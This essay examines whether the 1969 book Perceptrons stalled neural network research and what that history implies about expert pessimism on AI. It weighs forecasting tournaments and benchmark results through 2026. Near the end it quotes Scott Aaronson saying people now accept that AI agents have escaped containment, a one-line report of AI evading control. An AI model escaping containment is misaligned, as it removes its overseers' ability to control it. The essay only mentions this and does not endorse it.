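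Neural network research continued in the 1970s on a small scale, mostly away from the main AI laboratories. James Anderson in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and David Willshaw in Britain worked on networks that store memories. Christoph von der Malsburg modelled how connections in the visual system organize themselves, and Stephen Grossberg studied networks that learn without a teacher. The field was relatively strong in Europe. James Lighthill's 1973 report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI.

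The exclusion was more thorough within computer science. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, that by the 1980s neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks and most computer science departments had no place for them. Much of the related work on pattern recognition took place in engineering schools. A student who learned AI from textbooks of that time could easily have concluded that neural network research had ended.

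Some people moved away from neural networks after 1969 for reasons that had little to do with the book. Hinton remembers that his supervisor, Longuet-Higgins, was won over by the working program in Winograd's thesis on language. But Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, blamed Minsky and Papert directly. He wrote of their "political hostility" to his discoveries and said everyone who managed to work on neural networks in those years had felt the dampening effect.

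The best evidence for step 2 is Paul Werbos's story. As a doctoral student at Harvard, Werbos worked out a form of backpropagation and saw that it could train a multilayer perceptron. In 1970 or 1971 he took the idea to Minsky. By his account, he told Minsky that the method got around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and Minsky replied that it was unpromising and that he didn't want Werbos working with him at MIT. A paper on multilayer perceptrons did not satisfy Werbos's thesis committee, so in his 1974 thesis he applied the method to a model of nationalism and mentioned neural networks only in passing. In 1981 he proposed a neural network project to a mathematician at MIT, who turned him down.

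Most of this account comes from Werbos, but Minsky confirmed part of it. When Olazaran asked him about funding, Minsky brought up Werbos's idea himself and said he had not considered it practical, because methods of that kind usually got stuck on a poor solution. Werbos had the technique that Widrow and SRI had lacked, but he got no support from Minsky, the best-known critic of neural networks. Rumelhart, who helped reinvent the method in the 1980s, said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publishing it. Minsky would presumably have given the same answer if he had never written Perceptrons, but the field's low standing made it harder for Werbos to find anyone else to ask.

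Counts of papers or grants from before and after 1969 would be better evidence than any of these memories. The counts Olazaran reports come from the revival. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, two researchers at MIT, collected 2,740 abstracts from 1969 to 1988 and estimated that the field grew from 200 to 1,200 people between 1986 and 1988. In their 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers, a quarter had entered the field before 1984. These figures show how small the field was before it took off, but not how much it had shrunk, because they include no count from the 1960s and the survey missed everyone who had given up.

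There are only impressions of how much neural network research was under way in the 1960s, and Minsky's estimate grew with time. *Perceptrons* (1969) refers to "perhaps as many as a hundred groups" experimenting with perceptrons. Twenty years later, Minsky told Olazaran there had been "maybe thousands of projects". If the lower figure is closer to the truth, there was less research for the book to end.

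The story that Perceptrons ended neural network research was also useful to more people than Olazaran's thesis suggests. In 1981 it flattered Minsky. In 1988 DARPA, formerly ARPA, published a study that said the agency had largely abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert pointed out the XOR problem. The study led to a proposal for a $390 million neural network programme, of which the agency approved a first $33 million. The story made the field a better candidate for new money because it implied that neural networks had been abandoned by mistake, not because researchers had run out of ideas.

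Neural networks attracted a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s and then stayed marginal until the 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM. Backpropagation was well known by then and no famous book opposed the research, so the field could evidently stall without one.

### Could the computers of the 1960s have trained useful networks?

If the hardware was too weak for neural networks to achieve much, the book did the field little harm. Minsky and Papert gave Olazaran different answers about the hardware. Papert said the experiments that made backpropagation famous were so small that anybody could have run them "even in the 1960s". Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for a method that typically needed 100,000 repetitions.

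Papert was right about the smallest demonstrations. The network he mocked for taking 2,232 steps to learn XOR has fewer than ten weights and thresholds, so each step takes about 100 arithmetic operations and the whole run takes about 220,000. The IBM 704 that simulated Rosenblatt's first perceptron in 1958 could do several thousand operations a second, so it would have needed about a minute.

The networks that impressed people in the 1990s were larger. TD-Gammon, which taught itself to play backgammon very well, took roughly 2 × 10¹³ operations to train. The fastest computer of 1970, the CDC 7600, cost about $5 million and managed around 10 million operations a second in practice, so the training would have taken it 23 days of continuous running. Special hardware might have been faster. A grid of magnetic cores with 10,000 weights, each updated 10,000 times a second, would do 10⁸ operations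 a second and finish in a little over two days. But that assumes the cores could hold their values accurately enough and that somebody could build circuits to carry the errors backwards.

Even then, it is hard to see who would have paid. Memory was expensive, and a neural network has to fetch all its weights each time it produces an answer, whereas a conventional program can do a great deal by reusing a few instructions. There were customers for networks that could read handwritten digits, though not for ones that played backgammon. But Bell Laboratories started work on dig reading in the mid-1980s, with examples supplied by the US Postal Service, and the system went into commercial cheque-reading machines only in 1996.

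Researchers in the 1960s lacked an idea they needed for even a small demonstration of backpropagation. The method multiplies by the slope of each unit's curve, and the units of that period had no useful slope. Their output jumped from no to yes at the threshold and was flat everywhere else, so a small change in a weight usually changed nothing and didn't show which way to adjust it. Werbos remembers Minsky objecting that every modeller knew neurons worked in this all-or-nothing way. Widrow came very close, since his rule for a single layer already followed the slope of the error to reduce it, and Rumelhart's group later derived backpropagation by generalizing that rule.

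If someone had found that step in 1962, Widrow and the SRI group would have lost their main technical reason for leaving, and *Perceptrons* would have been a different book. Removing the book alone would have changed much less. Both groups would still have left, and Rosenblatt would still have been short of money and would still have died in 1971. The book most plausibly did harm in the twelve years between Werbos's thesis and the 1986 paper, when the method existed but hardly anyone wanted it for neural networks. Minsky and Papert bear some of the blame for that, but the field probably didn't lose anything like twelve years of useful technology, given what computers could do in 1974.

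## What the episode shows about expert pessimism

People who make the Perceptrons argument conclude that, because Minsky and Papert misjudged multilayer networks, experts who are pessimistic about AI today deserve little weight.

### Minsky was an optimist about AI

Minsky doubted one method, but he still expected machines to become intelligent soon. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early AI predictions for Open Philanthropy, quotes Minsky as saying in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967, while he and Papert were working on *Perceptrons*, Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

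A generation is 25 or 30 years, so Minsky's 1967 prediction put AI no later than 1997. He was too pessimistic about neural networks and too optimistic about AI. Someone in 1967 who knew he was underestimating neural networks, and moved his date for AI earlier to correct for it, would have made the prediction less accurate.

An even bolder forecast that people often attribute to Minsky may not be his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could roam the Moon for months with the right equipment. Minsky later said that at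 the time he had expected such a machine to take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range is from 1981. The Conversation repeated the *Life* forecast as fact in 2024.

Other leading researchers were optimists too. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Published predictions may exaggerate the optimism, since most early AI papers gave no dates and optimists had more reason to write theirs down. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI is better evidence. Of those who estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later than that (the figures are rounded). Three years after *Perceptrons*, then, the typical expert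 was too optimistic about AI as a whole, since well over half expected adult human intelligence by 2022.

According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a couple of decades, partly because they had learned from earlier failed predictions. So some of the later pessimism was a correction for earlier optimism. Muehlhauser did the study because people in 2016 were still drawing that lesson, arguing that AI's long record of hype meant current forecasts were probably too optimistic.

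### The doubts that turned out right

The perceptron also serves as a warning against hype. In 1958 the New York Times cited the Navy as saying that it would lead to a machine that could walk, talk, reproduce and be "conscious of its existence". It took more than sixty years to build a machine that talked well. The Conversation compares the Navy's claims with current talk of human-level AI and advises readers to remember how earlier booms ended. Whether the perceptron's history discredits the enthusiasts or the doubters depends on whether the story starts with those claims or with the publication of Perceptrons in 1969.

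Expert doubts that turn out to be correct are rarely retold as anecdotes. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that simulating the brain neuron by neuron had "a long-range future", but he expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. His pessimism about neural networks was right. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the symbolic methods of the day in 1965, and AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented him. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's critique to be poor, but after reading it he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

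How much weight a dismissal deserves depends on how often experts dismiss methods that fail and how often they dismiss methods that succeed. Suppose 20 of 100 new methods will eventually work, and experts dismiss 90 percent of the failures and 60 percent of the successes. They then dismiss 72 methods that fail and 12 that work. A dismissed method therefore has a 12/84, or about 14 percent, chance of working, compared with 20 percent for all 100 methods.

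These imaginary experts reject three out of five good methods, but their rejection is still evidence against a method, because they are even more likely to reject a bad one. A historian who studied only the successes would not see how often the experts rejected bad methods, and might conclude that their rejections were worthless.

*Perceptrons* is one famous case of experts dismissing a method that later worked. It shows that the share of successes experts dismiss, 60 percent here, is above zero, but it gives no information about the share of failures they dismiss, 90 percent here. Even if experts dismissed every method that later worked, a dismissal would raise the chance that a method works only from 20 percent to 20/92, or about 22 percent. Betting against experts makes sense only if they also approve a large share of the failures.

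### Did the experts make the same mistake four times?

Defenders of the argument can reply that experts doubted neural networks at other times too. Minsky and Papert repeated their doubts in 1988. Before 2012, most computer vision researchers had a low opinion of neural networks. Ilya Sutskever, one of the students who built the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, said in a remark quoted by Gwern that "people didn't believe large neural networks could be trained". Before GPT-3, many researchers expected the gains from making models larger to run out.

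Several cases of experts dismissing methods that later worked are stronger evidence of expert pessimism if the cases are independent. Suppose one person thinks experts dismiss 60 percent of the methods that later work, and another thinks they dismiss 90 percent. Each case favours the 90 percent estimate by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Four independent cases favour it by 1.5⁴, or about 5. If all four had a single cause, they would count as one case and the factor would stay at 1.5.

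The cases from 1969 and 1988 aren't independent, since the same two people were defending the same book. The vision researchers of 2012 were different people with different evidence, but Gwern's *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* proposes a cause that covers them as well. In Gwern's account, when computers are weak, a researcher gets better results by building in knowledge by hand, so the general method that will eventually win looks worst. Its poor results discourage investment, and without investment nobody can run the many failed experiments it takes to find the right techniques. This cycle ends only when computing becomes so cheap that people can afford those experiments on almost no funding.

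Gwern thinks connectionism could not have won in the 1970s with or without Minsky, and asks whether those who ignored it were "wrong, or just unlucky". Gwern usually trusts trend graphs but could not remember one that would have justified believing in neural networks. If that is right, people who doubted neural networks from 1969 to 2012 all made the same mistake for the same reason.

GPT-3 is a better second case. By 2020, graphs showed performance improving smoothly with model size, yet the doubters included people who had built their careers on deep learning. According to Gwern, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, expected to have to reproduce the abilities of a mammal's brain module by module, and did not believe in scaling as OpenAI did. So the history contains something like two independent errors, both about whether a method that works modestly when small will work well when large. That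 is a reason to distrust this kind of doubt, but a weaker reason to distrust doubts about, say, how quickly businesses will adopt AI.

Yudkowsky and Gwern, who both worry about AI, also underestimated neural networks, though neither had the motive that Gwern attributes to AI researchers, a wish to stay respectable. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years, and he objected to people who still presented them as a revolutionary idea. He added that the record of failure by itself proved nothing. His defenders concede that he got the timing wrong but say his main complaint was that such opaque systems would be very hard to make safe. Gwern was "highly skeptical" of the scaling hypothesis in the 2000s and admitted in 2020 to having been wrong.

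### Forecasts scored against outcomes

Scored forecasts largely avoid the bias of remembered anecdotes, because people commit to a number before the outcome and the organisers count successes as well as failures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, including experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI then achieved.

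| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a 21 percent probability happens about one time in five, so no single row, except perhaps the last, shows that the experts forecast badly. All four errors were in the same direction, but again they aren't independent, since rapid progress in language models lay behind all of them. The experts were also less wrong than the superforecasters, so a reader who had relied on good general forecasters instead would have done worse.

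The tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed only 0.01 million. So the experts were pessimistic about AI specifically, not about technology in general.

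Experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, and djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts dozens of open problems that AI had solved or helped to solve in the preceding few months. Gary Marcus had called a July 2025 forecast of such progress "pure fantasy".

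In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts about the Millennium problems. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), those who gave low probabilities said that known techniques work on olympiad problems but not on Millennium problems, and that the current kind of AI could not produce deep new concepts. Several thought it would take an entirely new architecture. Their reasoning is close to Minsky and Papert's 1988 case against toy problems and uniform networks. This similarity supports the unstated premise of the Perceptrons argument, that today's doubters share the old doubters' error, much better than the events of 1969 do.

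Some of the low numbers reflect a prize rule rather than pessimism. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, and the panel's question required that acceptance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only 2 percent for 2027 because of this rule, but 40 percent for 2030. However, a two-year wait can't explain a median of 2054.

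Experts made a smaller version of the same error about programming. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that AI would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In spring 2026 the panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. A model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

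Todd finds that over 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts less. Those who expected slightly too much were mostly the heads of AI companies. Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and so might be expected to welcome this result, but most of the misses among Todd's own forecasts, scored in the same article, were also too low.

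Other scored forecasts are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They expected 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and the best model got 80.9. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true figure. But they forecast $16 billion in combined annualized revenue for three leading AI companies, and the total reached $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reported a similar pattern on Planned Obsolescence, with forecasts somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

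Famous AI forecasts have often expected too much. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as misses, all for being too optimistic. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its score, like the story of *Perceptrons*, isn't representative of forecasts in general. Still, Hinton was right about neural networks for forty years and then overestimated their effect on radiology.

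### What survives of the two conclusions

For tests of technical ability, it still makes sense to shift expert forecasts earlier. Since 2022, experts have mostly expected benchmark scores and mathematical results later than they came, sometimes by years and once by decades. *Perceptrons* adds very little to this recent evidence.

The implications for the arrival of human-level AI are less clear. The panel's experts, assuming it comes before 2100, give a median date of 2050 for AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters give 2047. Nobody can score those dates yet, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record on this question. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.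 Some of those with late dates, such as the researcher Ege Erdil, expect fast progress on benchmarks but doubt that benchmarks measure how much progress is still needed. According to Todd, most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Still, it would be strange to correct experts' benchmark forecasts but leave their 2050 date unchanged, since many of them presumably reason about both in the same way. The record justifies an earlier date but doesn't show how much earlier it should be. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, the researchers behind the scenario *AI 2027*, who follow progress closely, moved their dates later during 2025, and then two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

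The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-term risk. This result does not support the argument that fears of disaster deserve more trust when the people who hold them foresaw fast progress.

The weak form of the argument is that expert doubt is no reason to put off precautions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites repeated surprises to argue that institutions plan around forecasts and have too little time when AI outpaces them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment and solved Millennium problems. He complains that people now accept that such things have happened but name a new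 test. Aaronson is reconstructing a common attitude from memory, not citing a scored forecast. But his argument is only that people should keep to what they said, so it would hold even if experts had an excellent record.

The case for precautions holds even if the experts are right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it does come, a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2039. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, only 13 years away.
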